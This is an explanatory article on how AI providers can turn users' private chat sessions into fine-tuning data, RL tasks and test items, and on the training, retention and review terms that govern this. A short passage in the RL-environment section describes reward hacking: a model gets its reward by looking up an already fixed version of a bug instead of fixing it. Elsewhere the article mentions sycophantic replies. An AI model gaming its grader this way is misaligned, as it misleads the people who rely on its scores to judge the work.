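# Training AI models on users' private prompts: how it can be done, prevented and detected

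## How conversations can be used to train a language model

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a program that produces text by predicting one word after another. The company that runs the assistant (the provider) is usually training its next model at the same time. Suppose a mathematician pastes the draft of an unpublished proof into the assistant and asks it to find errors. The assistant objects to the fourth lemma, she explains why the objection is wrong, and after two hours she has a correct proof. The provider now has her draft and the whole conversation. It could use the draft to improve its next model in several different ways, some of which would leave no trace of her wording.

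Providers openly say that they train on conversations. OpenAI's help article *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists users among the company's main sources of training material, alongside the public internet and data from partner firms. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", unless the user opts out. The article does not specify what "further training" consists of.

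### What a session contains

The prompts a user types are a small part of what a provider receives, especially when the model works as an agent, opening files and running commands by itself. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions, each one user's whole exchange with a model, from open-source developers who had opted into public logging. Users' prompts make up 229,000 of the 11.6 million logged events, about 2%. The rest include 2 million tool calls (single actions by the agent, such as reading a file), the output of those calls, progress messages and, in more than 6,600 sessions, the model's written reasoning.

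The logs also record how developers reacted to the agents' work. In half of all turns, developers corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it. The logging tool links each session to the code the developer finally saved and records who wrote each line. Baumann and colleagues used these records to calculate that 59% of the agents' code survived. A single session can therefore contain a request, failed attempts, complaints and an answer that the developer accepted.

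The researchers point out that these users were early adopters working in public. People with private code may complain more or less often, but their logs probably have a similar make-up, since most of the logs studied came from ordinary commercial tools, about 69% of them from Anthropic's Claude Code. A provider may see less than the researchers did, because if a developer saves the final version outside the assistant, the provider may never learn which lines were kept. But 12.6% of the prompts concerned git, which programmers use to save and share versions of their code, so many developers do save their work inside the session. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* explains that a user's training settings apply to everything the company's coding agent processes, including the screenshots it takes while operating a computer.

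The mathematician's session would similarly contain her draft, any papers she uploaded, the approaches she rejected, her reasons for rejecting them, and her final proof.

### Imitation and practice

Providers train a model in stages. In the first, pre-training, the model processes a huge amount of text and predicts each next word. OpenAI gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early guesses are close to random. After each error, training slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make a better guess more likely. OpenAI says its models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on". The weights don't contain a file of sentences, but a model can still repeat passages from its training text, and OpenAI says it removes duplicate content to reduce that risk.

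Post-training comes next and shapes what the model can do and how it behaves. One common method, supervised fine-tuning, continues the next-word prediction on a smaller set of chosen examples. The trainers supply a question and a good answer for the model to imitate, and the training software adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead makes its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well.

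*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating practice tasks automatically, describes the basic arithmetic. The model writes a group of candidate solutions to a question. A verifier *V* gives each solution *a* a reward *r* = *V*(*a*), which is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The update then makes rewarded solutions more probable and the others less probable. Many current methods compare each solution's reward with the group's average. If one of eight solutions is correct, the average is 0.125, so the correct solution counts for +0.875 and each wrong one for −0.125. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

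Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trained its own model with a group method of this kind. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes sampling a problem, having the model produce several solutions and updating the weights according to their quality. Before RL, Cursor took an existing open model, continued its pre-training on code and fine-tuned it briefly.

Fine-tuning and RL need different kinds of data. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI and heard that fine-tuning can work from a single good example of a solved task. RL needs many attempts of differing quality and a grader that can reliably tell them apart. A conversation that ends in a polished answer is therefore suited to fine-tuning, while one that contains a hard problem with a checkable answer is suited to RL.

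### The parts of an RL environment

A model practices in an RL environment, which consists of a task, the files and tools for attempting it, and a grader that scores the attempt. (The industry uses these terms loosely; Barber and Denain count the grader as part of the task.) In coding, the task might be to fix a bug in a copy of a project's code, with the project's own tests as the grader. In mathematics, it might be to prove a given theorem using Lean, a proof checker that serves as the grader by accepting a proof only if every step follows.

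The result of training depends heavily on the grader. The people Barber and Denain spoke to worried most about reward hacking, where a model gets the reward without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might look up a later version of the project in which a programmer had already fixed it.

### Four uses of one session

The provider could train a model to imitate the mathematician's session by adding the transcript, or just the finished proof, to the fine-tuning examples. Training on her wording would change the weights directly, and the next model would be somewhat more likely to produce her argument when someone raised the same problem.

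The provider could instead use only the problem as a training task. A contractor or another model extracts the statement of her fourth lemma, sets up Lean as the grader and has the new model try to prove it a hundred times. The new model doesn't need to see her proof. Training reinforces its own successful attempts, which may look nothing like hers, so a later search of its output for her sentences could find nothing. The training would still draw on her work, because she had worked out which lemma was worth proving and that it could be proved.

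Her reactions can also be used as feedback. When she told the assistant that its objection was wrong, she was in effect grading its reply. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate the success of each coding session from 0 to 100. They suggest using such ratings for reward modelling, which means training a model to predict how good a reply is.

The provider could also keep the session out of training and use it as a test item. Cursor does this with its own engineers' coding sessions, which supply the tasks in its internal test, CursorBench. In one task, the engineer complains in a couple of lines that a program reports failure although its second and third attempts succeeded, and the model has to find the cause from the code and the server logs. *SWE-Together* (2026), a public benchmark for coding agents, consists entirely of sessions that developers released openly. Test items help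 a company decide which version of a model to keep and what to work on next, although testing does not itself change the model's weights. A user who objects to any commercial use of her draft may therefore see little difference between testing and training.

In practice, these uses overlap. *PhoneWorld* (2026), a system that builds practice apps for phone-operating agents, defines a task by a goal, a starting state, a step limit and a program that verifies the result. The resulting pass or fail can serve as a test score, as the reward in RL, or as a way to select successful attempts for a model to imitate later. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that AI companies keep the records of earlier practice runs and reuse them in other stages of training. One model could therefore practise on a problem from a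 private session, and a later model could be trained on a machine-written answer to it. When Barber and Denain asked the founder of a company that supplies environments how customers divided their use between RL and example answers, he thought it would be "pretty hard to answer".

Training on a session differs from looking it up. In a lookup, the system fetches the stored text while answering someone else and adds it to what the model reads, leaving the weights unchanged. Training changes the weights beforehand, so the model can later benefit from a session without anyone opening it again. OpenAI's position in its 2026 dispute with two mathematicians depends on this difference. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) states that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". It then says that OpenAI could not rule out, though it thought it unlikely,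 that de-identified data (data without names and other identifying details) from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Both statements can be true, because the first is about lookup and the second is about training.

### Why providers want real tasks

RL uses up tasks quickly. The Cursor Research Team never train on the same prompt twice. Kourabi and Patel observe that pre-training had the whole internet to draw on, whereas developers must build most RL tasks from scratch. Developers also need many of them. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a total of 320,000 agent-training tasks for a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi.

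The tasks must also be the right difficulty, since a model learns nothing from a task it always or never solves. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3% at the start, and a task might be ready to retire at around 70%. A set of tasks therefore becomes less useful as the model improves.

Prices in early 2026, when the interviews took place, reflected this. Most interviewees put a single task at $200 to $2,000, though an especially complex software engineering task could cost $20,000. Mechanize, an environment company, estimated that a developer then spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so a bad task can waste more money than its low price saves. A faithful copy of a workplace product like Slack could cost around $300,000. Contracts often ran to six or seven figures a quarter, and exclusive rights multiplied the price by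 four or five. One founder said that managing the experts who write tasks and controlling quality was harder than finding them. Mathematics seemed to be becoming less of a priority because its tasks are easy to make and the skill carries over less well to other work, but that view may be out of date, since OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came months later.

Eighteen people is a small sample, and some of them sell environments and benefit from talk of strong demand. Later reports also suggest that demand is strong. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, estimates that the AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on environments, but it relies on Epoch AI for its figures. *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Qiezi, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, provides more independent evidence. Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce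 training data and judge models' answers, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% from companies that build AI models. Roughly two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to the professionals.

That last figure suggests why users' sessions are attractive. Experts with hard problems are expensive, and users bring their problems for free or even pay a subscription to do so. These problems are also closer to real work than those in public tests. The median request in CursorBench is 390 characters long, against 1,185 to 3,055 in the public tests that Cursor compared it with, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10 in those tests. The answer to a private problem is also not on the internet. According to the Cursor Research Team, OpenAI stopped reporting results on one well-known public coding test after it found evidence that models could produce the official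 fixes from memory.

Kourabi and Patel describe two ways to gather training tasks, manual work and "high signal user data". They say this data allowed Cursor and Windsurf, which both make coding tools, to train competitive models without a large laboratory's resources. Barber and Denain agree that Cursor can build training tasks from user data. Both accounts are by outsiders and describe a general practice. Much more evidence would be needed to show that a particular session became a particular task.

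Providers can also get training tasks without using private sessions. Xiaomi based 90,000 of its 320,000 tasks on real requests from issues on the code-sharing site GitHub, and generated the prompts for the rest. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that turned 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub into 21,336 usable tasks. The yield was poor, but the proposed changes were free and openly available. A model's skill in some field is therefore weak evidence that its provider trained it on anyone's private work in that field. Private sessions also have the drawback that they rarely come with a grader, so a provider that wants the model to practise on a problem from one has to supply the grader.

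## What providers keep, and what their terms let them train on

A provider can build a grader around a problem from a user's session only if it has kept the session. If it follows its own terms, those terms must also permit training. Whether they do depends on the type of account, its default setting, when the user changed that setting, and several exceptions that apply whatever the user chose. How long the provider keeps the session limits how many later models could be trained on it.

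Most of these terms use the word "may", so they permit a provider to train on a session without committing it to do so. It takes other evidence to establish that the provider trained on a session the terms cover.

### Which account the session came from

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both treat personal accounts differently from business ones. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, training is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. It is off by default for ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, and for the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. Organisations can opt in, and OpenAI says the data they share helps it find usage patterns, measure model quality and plan later testing and training.

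Anthropic trains on chats from its consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max) if the user's setting allows it. By default, it does not train on inputs or outputs from its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API. Anthropic describes these policies in two help articles, one for consumers and one for commercial customers, both titled *Is my data used for model training?*

Knowing which tool someone used is therefore not enough to tell whether the provider may train on their prompts. Claude Code falls under the consumer rules when a programmer signs in with a personal plan, and under the commercial rules when an employer pays for it through the API. Similarly, OpenAI will not train by default on the draft of the mathematician with the unpublished proof if she uses a ChatGPT Edu account from her university, but it may if she pastes the same draft into her own Plus account.

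GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, also treats business and personal accounts differently. thingdone's *Opting Out of GitHub Copilot Model Training*, a guide by a private individual, explains that contracts exclude Business and Enterprise customers from training. People with personal accounts have to disable the "Allow GitHub to use my data for AI model training" setting on each account they own.

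When someone uses a model through another company's app, the model provider's terms and the app company's terms both apply to their data. If a coding tool such as Cursor sends a request containing a user's code to Claude through the API, Anthropic's commercial terms restrict what Anthropic does with it. Cursor also receives the code, and its own terms govern what it does with its copy.

### What providers do by default

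The most thorough comparison of consumer terms is *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates these companies have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to more specific ones. They also opened a new account with each chatbot to collect any documents a new user would see, which brought the total to 28. They labelled the passages by hand because they worried that language models would make errors. Their categories came mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's labels.

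They concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default, and that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep at least some chats indefinitely. Four of the six also appeared to train on children's chats. Important facts were often missing from the main privacy policy and were found instead in a help article or a notice for one product. The team had to read six documents for OpenAI alone.

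The evidence about defaults is stronger for some companies than for others. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot, and their summary table marks Amazon "Not Specified". For Google, they report no clear way to opt out in the text but list one in the table. They also assume that a company whose policy says it "may" train on chats does so unless it explicitly rules this out. That assumption is sensible for a user deciding what to type, but too strong for someone trying to show that a company trained on a particular chat.

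The table below compares the personal versions of five companies' products. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic reflect their terms in late 2026. Those for Google, Meta and Microsoft come from King and colleagues and date from May 2025, so anyone checking a recent session should look up the current terms.

| Products | Training by default | Opt-out | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
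| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes, for new conversations; separate setting for full Codex environments | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Claude and Claude Code (Anthropic) | The user has to choose; King and colleagues count this as yes | Yes, for new and earlier chats | Up to 5 years if the user allows training; otherwise 30 days, with exceptions |
| Gemini (Google) | Yes | Yes, but hard to find | 18 months, which users can change to 3 or 36; 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen |
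| Meta AI (Meta) | Yes | No clear route | As long as Meta needs them |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Yes | Yes | Not indefinitely |

The terms also differ on what counts as part of a chat. In 2025 Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files from training, so a proof attached as a file would have had more protection than one pasted into the chat. OpenAI's terms say it may use files and images. Meta's terms also covered posts, photos and captions on its other services, but not private messages. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* reports a later change at Google, which will train by default on photos and other material that people upload through Search unless they opt out.

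### Anthropic's change of default in 2025

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly opted in. That August, it announced that users would have to choose whether to allow training. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes a pop-up window in which existing users had to accept the new terms and make this choice. After October 8, 2025, they could not continue using Claude without choosing. New users choose when they sign up. If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep the data for five years instead of 30 days.

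Anthropic presented this as "giving users the choice". Writing for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, Wheeler (2025) described it in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* as a move from opt-in to opt-out. King and colleagues classify it the same way. For a particular session, the user's selection matters more than the label. Anyone who continued using Claude after October 8 must have made a selection, and Anthropic should be able to establish what it was and when the user made it.

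The exact date matters most for sessions from the weeks around the policy change. Wheeler says the new policy took effect on September 25. *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, Anthropic's log of changes, lists September 28 and then a postponement to October 8. But the new terms applied immediately to anyone who accepted them early, so two people who used Claude on the same day in September could have been under different terms.

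The change covered only new or resumed chats, so a conversation started in 2024 came under the new terms if the user added a message to it in November 2025 with training switched on.

### When the user opted out

OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations once a user opts out, but makes no such promise about earlier ones. If the mathematician finished her proof in May and opted out in June, the terms would still let OpenAI train on the May session. The terms are also unclear about whether OpenAI may train on an old conversation that a user continues after opting out.

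Anthropic's opt-out reaches further back. According to the company's *How long do you store my data?*, switching training off also excludes a user's previous chats from future training, but does not remove them from training runs in progress or from finished models. A June opt-out would therefore protect the May session only if Anthropic had not already begun a run that included it.

OpenAI keeps saved chats in the user's history after an opt-out, so the user has to delete them separately. Archiving a chat does not affect whether OpenAI can train on it. If the user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless it has to keep the chat for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified it and cut its link to the account. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) connects that last exception to users who allowed training. OpenAI (2025) also says that it separates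 conversations from accounts before using them to improve its models. Deleting a chat is therefore least likely to remove it if OpenAI has already prepared it for training. If no link to the account remains, a search of the account may not find the chat either.

A screenshot of today's settings is poor evidence about a session from last year, because the setting at the time and any change since both matter. One switch may also not have covered everything. OpenAI's main setting, "Improve the model for everyone", applies across web and mobile for signed-in users, but only to the browser in which they chose it for signed-out users. Voice mode and memory have their own controls. The memory control determines whether ChatGPT uses earlier chats to personalise its answers, and switching it off does not stop training.

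### Exceptions that override an opt-out

The feedback button is the easiest exception to trigger. If a user who has opted out gives a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Suppose the mathematician has training switched off and clicks thumbs-down on the assistant's mistaken objection to her fourth lemma. OpenAI's terms then let it train on her draft, her corrections and the finished proof, even if she meant only to report one bad answer.

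Anthropic also stores the whole conversation for up to five years when a user submits feedback, and may use it for training. It first removes the link to the user's identity. It leaves out raw content from connectors, which give Claude access to services such as Google Drive, but keeps text that the user copied into the conversation. This also applies to business customers, so an employee who submits feedback can release a conversation that the employer's contract would otherwise have protected. Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can prevent this by disabling the feedback button for everyone in the organisation. OpenAI's API customers can also release data by giving feedback in the Playground, a web page for trying out models.

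OpenAI's ordinary training setting covers tasks in Codex, its coding agent. A separate setting, "Include environments", controls whether OpenAI may also train on additional context from the user's Codex environments, the workspaces in which the agent runs. Opting out in ChatGPT or through OpenAI's privacy portal does not change this second setting. Elsewhere, OpenAI calls this additional training "full environments" training, but its help articles do not list what a full environment contains or state whether the setting is on by default.

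If the additional context includes a project's code and tests, the provider has much of what it needs for an RL environment. OpenAI does not say that it turns Codex environments into practice tasks, but someone investigating whether private code reached training should ask whether each of the two settings was on.

Another exception affects security researchers. OpenAI runs Trusted Access programs, including Daybreak, for people doing more sensitive work. It may use content from Daybreak sessions on a personal account to improve its models, even if the user has turned training off. OpenAI says the purpose is to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. The user's training setting still applies outside those sessions.

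Conversations that a safety system flags may also follow different rules. Anthropic may use flagged chats to improve its detection of rule-breaking, which includes training models for its Safeguards team, even if the user has opted out of training. The stated purpose is narrower than general model improvement, since a classifier that spots dangerous requests is a different product from the next Claude, but it means that opting out does not prevent all training.

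Some modes keep a chat out of ordinary training. OpenAI does not train on Temporary Chats, though it may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user saves one, it becomes a regular chat and follows the account's training setting. Anthropic does not use Incognito chats to improve Claude, even for users who otherwise allow training. A session in one of these modes may therefore not be covered by the user's general permission to train, even if the account's main setting was on.

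### How long the data stays available

A provider that keeps old sessions can use them to train later models. A problem that was too hard for a 2025 model might be a suitable practice task for a 2027 model. Under Anthropic's five-year retention period, a chat from late 2025 could remain in the company's training pipelines, in de-identified form, until late 2030. The user can withdraw it earlier by deleting it or switching training off, but neither step changes a model already trained on it.

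If Anthropic's automated systems flag a consumer chat for violating its usage policy, the company keeps the prompts and replies for up to two years and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven. A score would help an investigator find out that the company had flagged a session, but the conversation itself might already have been deleted.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a shorter limit for API customers. The company deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days unless the customer uses a service that stores files for longer, the law requires retention, or Anthropic needs the data to enforce its usage policy. Some customers have negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider keeps nothing after answering, apart from stated exceptions.

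Anthropic narrowed that option in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the company planned to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models, the Mythos models and the Fable models built on them, and expected the decision to be unpopular. Anthropic says some attacks become visible only across several requests, so it wants to look for patterns of misuse. OpenAI also wants to detect attacks spread over several conversations, but was previewing a way to do so with zero retention.

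The new rule does not by itself permit training, and Anthropic's default is still not to train on business data. But outsiders can no longer conclude that the provider has no stored session from which to build a training task later, as they could under true zero retention. The provider now keeps sessions for 30 days, and the customer depends on it to use them only for safety.

### Project Lily and human review

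Permission to train on a conversation often includes permission for people to read it. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, reports that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies. The article relies on leaked internal documents and real prompts that 404 Media had seen. The operation, code-named Project Lily, aimed to improve the replies, for example by making them less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter users and agree with them).

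Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) describes reviewers who mostly assessed tone, such as whether a reply was condescending or used too many emojis. The guidelines barred ChatGPT from claiming human experience, as in "as a chef, I like to...". Reviewers also checked whether replies answered the prompt and flagged obvious mistakes, but did not otherwise grade accuracy. A separate operation handled threats of harm. One reviewer called the job "very rote", and it reportedly paid more than $50 an hour.

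Contractors could not see usernames, but they could see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, which sometimes revealed earlier uses of the chatbot or where the person might live (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). OpenAI said that the conversations were first processed by its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and masks personal information, but acknowledged that sensitive details could still get through. This filtering does not protect an unpublished proof, because removing the author's name leaves the mathematics intact.

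When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats, the company did not answer, but after publication it pointed to a help page. OpenAI's help article on consumer data says staff and service providers may access content for reasons that include improving model performance, unless the user has opted out. King and colleagues had already found mentions of human review in OpenAI's policies in May 2025. OpenAI had disclosed the practice, but where few users were likely to look.

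Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review. According to Constantin, the company said that this applies to users who turn on the training setting, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats. Meta's contractors have also read chats. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information they see, but that some personalisation projects allow them access to it. King and colleagues cite reporters who identified at least one person from Meta chats that contractors had shared with them.

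Project Lily is good evidence that outside workers read private conversations and that OpenAI uses their judgements to improve ChatGPT, but weak evidence that OpenAI searches those conversations for valuable problems. A reviewer counting emojis has little reason to notice a new lemma, and the reporting on the project does not describe anyone turning a user's problem into a practice task.

### The providers' reasons and the critics' case

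Providers argue that training on real conversations improves their models. OpenAI says they expose its models to real-world problems, improve accuracy and safety, and help it understand what users need. Anthropic told users in 2025 that their data would help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning. It also expected the data to make its safety systems more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. Microsoft has argued that a more diverse set of conversations helps Copilot with regional languages and cultural references.

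These benefits are plausible reasons for having the data, but the dispute is mostly about how to ask for it. King and colleagues object that most people never change a default, especially when they can't see its effects. They criticize OpenAI's label, "Improve the model for everyone", for making users feel guilty about refusing. They also doubt that people can judge the risk, because people reveal more in a chat than in a search query and it is hard to isolate what one conversation contributed to a model. They want lawmakers to require opt-in consent.

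Anthropic competed with OpenAI and Google while training only on chats from consumers who had opted in, which weakens the claim that training by default is necessary. It later changed that policy, presumably because it expected to get more or better data. Requiring users to choose also gives them more notice than a setting they never see, although they may not understand what they are choosing.

It is harder to establish how many users misunderstand this. One person who works with the Project Lily prompts told Cox that users would not "imagine some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations, but that is one worker's impression. King and colleagues studied documents and did not survey chatbot users, though they cite earlier research in which people rarely read privacy policies and often misunderstood them. Their own difficulty is perhaps better evidence, since an ordinary user is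 unlikely to know one company's rules if a research team needs six documents to work them out.

The critics also object that businesses get stronger protection than individuals. Providers don't train on data from business accounts unless the company opts in, while individuals usually have to find a setting and switch it off. King and colleagues call this a "two-tiered system". It is worst for people who do valuable work without an employer's contract, such as an independent programmer, or a mathematician who uses a personal subscription because her department does not provide one.

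## How valuable prompts can be picked out of the logs

ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, according to Cox. Most of what they type would make poor practice material, because it is small talk, a request for personal advice or a question that any current model can answer. A provider looking for hard problems with checkable answers would have to discard nearly everything. It could do this with a series of filters, starting with those that need the least compute.

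No provider has published such a series of filters for its own users' sessions. Researchers have published most of the individual filters, usually after trying them on public collections of real chatbot conversations such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Their papers show what the filters can do and sometimes what they cost to run. The claim that a provider combines these filters to find training tasks in private sessions is an inference.

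*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), which tests whether models ask good clarifying questions, kept only 5% of about 100,000 queries. Simple rules about length and unsafe content removed 48.7% of the total. Language models then removed greetings, test messages and queries that made no sense out of context (39.3%), followed by queries with too little detail (6.1%). Another 0.9% failed at the labelling stage.

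Several of these projects read only the first message of each conversation. That would miss much of the mathematician's session on her unpublished proof, since the argument about her fourth lemma came after she had pasted in the draft. A provider would need to process whole sessions. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes one way to do this, in which an open model reads each complete conversation and writes a short summary of what the user wanted.

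### Permission and duplicates

A provider that follows its own terms starts by removing the sessions it may not train on. For OpenAI, with some exceptions, these are business sessions and conversations begun after an opt-out. This step works only if each session is stored with a correct record of its user's choice. It also raises the share of sessions from people who work without an employer's contract.

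The next step is to remove duplicates. *FactBench* (2024), a test of factual accuracy built from LMSYS-Chat-1M, removed 12.1% of its English prompts as duplicates. Some users had sent thousands of identical prompts, so it also removed any prompt that overlapped almost entirely with another. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* describes a stricter rule for WildChat. The rule drops a conversation if the first message contains a seven-word sequence that occurs more than 100 times in the whole collection, which catches templates that people copy and paste. Together with a language filter, it cut 826,319 conversations to 301,396.

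Word matching misses duplicate prompts that are phrased differently. Researchers find these with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which looks for undesirable behaviour in chatbots, removed prompts whose embeddings had a similarity above 0.85, where 1 is the maximum. If forty students paste in the same homework problem, a filter like this keeps one copy, and it also keeps an unpublished lemma because the lemma has no near-copies.

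OpenAI says it removes duplicates from its training data, but this does not show that it uses deduplication to search for rare problems.

### Sorting by subject

Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail a system that the company built to sort conversations at scale and study how people use Claude. A model first reads each conversation and records attributes such as its topic and language. The system turns the topic descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones using k-means, a standard method that assigns each item to the nearest of a set number of centres. Another model then reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary. Finally, the system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad headings down to narrow ones such as "Explain and analyze cancer immunology research and treatments".

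In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, against 5% for random guessing. A run over 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81. At that rate, sorting 100 million would cost about $49,000, less than many providers pay for a few dozen expert-written tasks. The price is low partly because the model that reads every chat is typically small, according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of Clio's privacy protections.

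The ordinary version of Clio would be bad at finding the mathematician's lemma, because it protects privacy by discarding groups with too few accounts or conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say that it is not useful for identifying rare behaviours. But Anthropic lets a small number of authorised safety staff use a version without those minimum sizes and link its results to individual accounts. The privacy limits are therefore optional, and a provider with a different purpose could run a similar system without them.

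A classifier, which gives each session a label such as "mathematics" or "hard", is better suited to finding single sessions. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports how well language models label prompts from visitors to LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. A DeepSeek model from March 2025 found 90% of the mathematics prompts but only 60% of the hard ones. Of the prompts it labelled as mathematics, 83% were mathematics. Current models would probably do better, but the gap between mathematics and difficulty is a reason to measure difficulty directly.

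A provider can screen messages with smaller models and save its best model for those that remain. *EUDAIMONIA* began with 3.2 million WildChat queries, but it would have been too expensive to have a leading model judge them all. A small model screened them first, a medium one screened what was left, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the remainder. Removing near-duplicates and checking the rest by hand left 322 queries. The aim was to find examples of bad chatbot behaviour, but the same method would work for hard mathematics.

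OpenAI has already classified conversations by scientific level. Its report *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) counts 8.4 million messages a week on advanced science and mathematics, from roughly 1.3 million users. According to Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026), the topics include research-level mathematics, and the numbers come from a random sample of anonymised conversations. OpenAI can therefore recognise such conversations, but a sample is enough to estimate a total, so the report isn't evidence that OpenAI has labelled every conversation or passed the labels to the people who choose training data.

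### Difficulty

Difficulty matters because group-based RL learns by comparing a model's attempts at the same problem. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method of this kind, takes the reward *r* of each of *G* attempts, here 1 or 0, and turns it into an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt:

advantage = (*r* − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

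Suppose one of 16 attempts passes. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation about 0.242, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If eight pass, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero. (Training software adds a tiny number to the denominator so that it never divides by zero.)

A problem is therefore useful only when its group is mixed. Let *p* be the model's pass rate, the probability that any one attempt succeeds, and assume that the attempts are independent. All *G* attempts pass with probability *p*^*G*, and all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*. That leaves

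chance of a mixed group = 1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*

| Pass rate *p* | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.06 |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.97 | nearly 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |
| 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) proves that the squared advantages add up to the same total in every mixed group, whether one attempt passed or half of them did. By this measure, a problem's pass rate affects how often it gives the model something to learn from, but not how much it gives each time. *DRIFT* (2026) uses the same formula to choose the range of pass rates, 0.2 to 0.8, in which it applies GRPO at full strength. At least 83.2% of groups in that range are mixed.

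Experts often bring problems from the upper rows of the table, because a mathematician has little reason to spend two hours on a lemma that the assistant proves every time. If the model succeeds on 2% of attempts, almost three in four groups of 16 are wasted. The provider can compensate by making 64 attempts per group, which raises the chance of a mixed group from 28% to 73%. This fits the low minimum pass rate, one success in 64 or 128 attempts, that Barber and Denain heard about in their interviews.

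If the model's pass rate on a problem is exactly zero, more attempts don't help, and the provider can't tell whether the problem is too hard for the model or impossible. One founder told Barber and Denain that an unsolved task might be infeasible unless a second person had worked it out without seeing the answer. A session that ends with a correct proof is similar evidence that the problem can be solved. The provider could then save the problem for later, because tasks at 0% can become learnable once the model has trained on easier ones.

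The proof could also make the problem usable for training sooner. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes giving the model the start of a known solution and having it finish the solution. On the hard problems in the study, ordinary GRPO found a correct answer within 16 attempts only about 35% of the time. Longer openings generally raised the success rate, so the model could learn from many of the problems it had failed to solve. A provider could do the same with the first half of the mathematician's proof. Training would then use her argument as well as her choice of problem, though there is no public evidence of a provider doing this with a user's work.

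Training on rare successes is also risky. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that the fewer attempts succeed, the larger the advantage each success receives, even if the model succeeded by luck. A model can guess a number much more easily than a full proof that a proof checker will accept, so a hard problem is worth more when the grader checks the reasoning.

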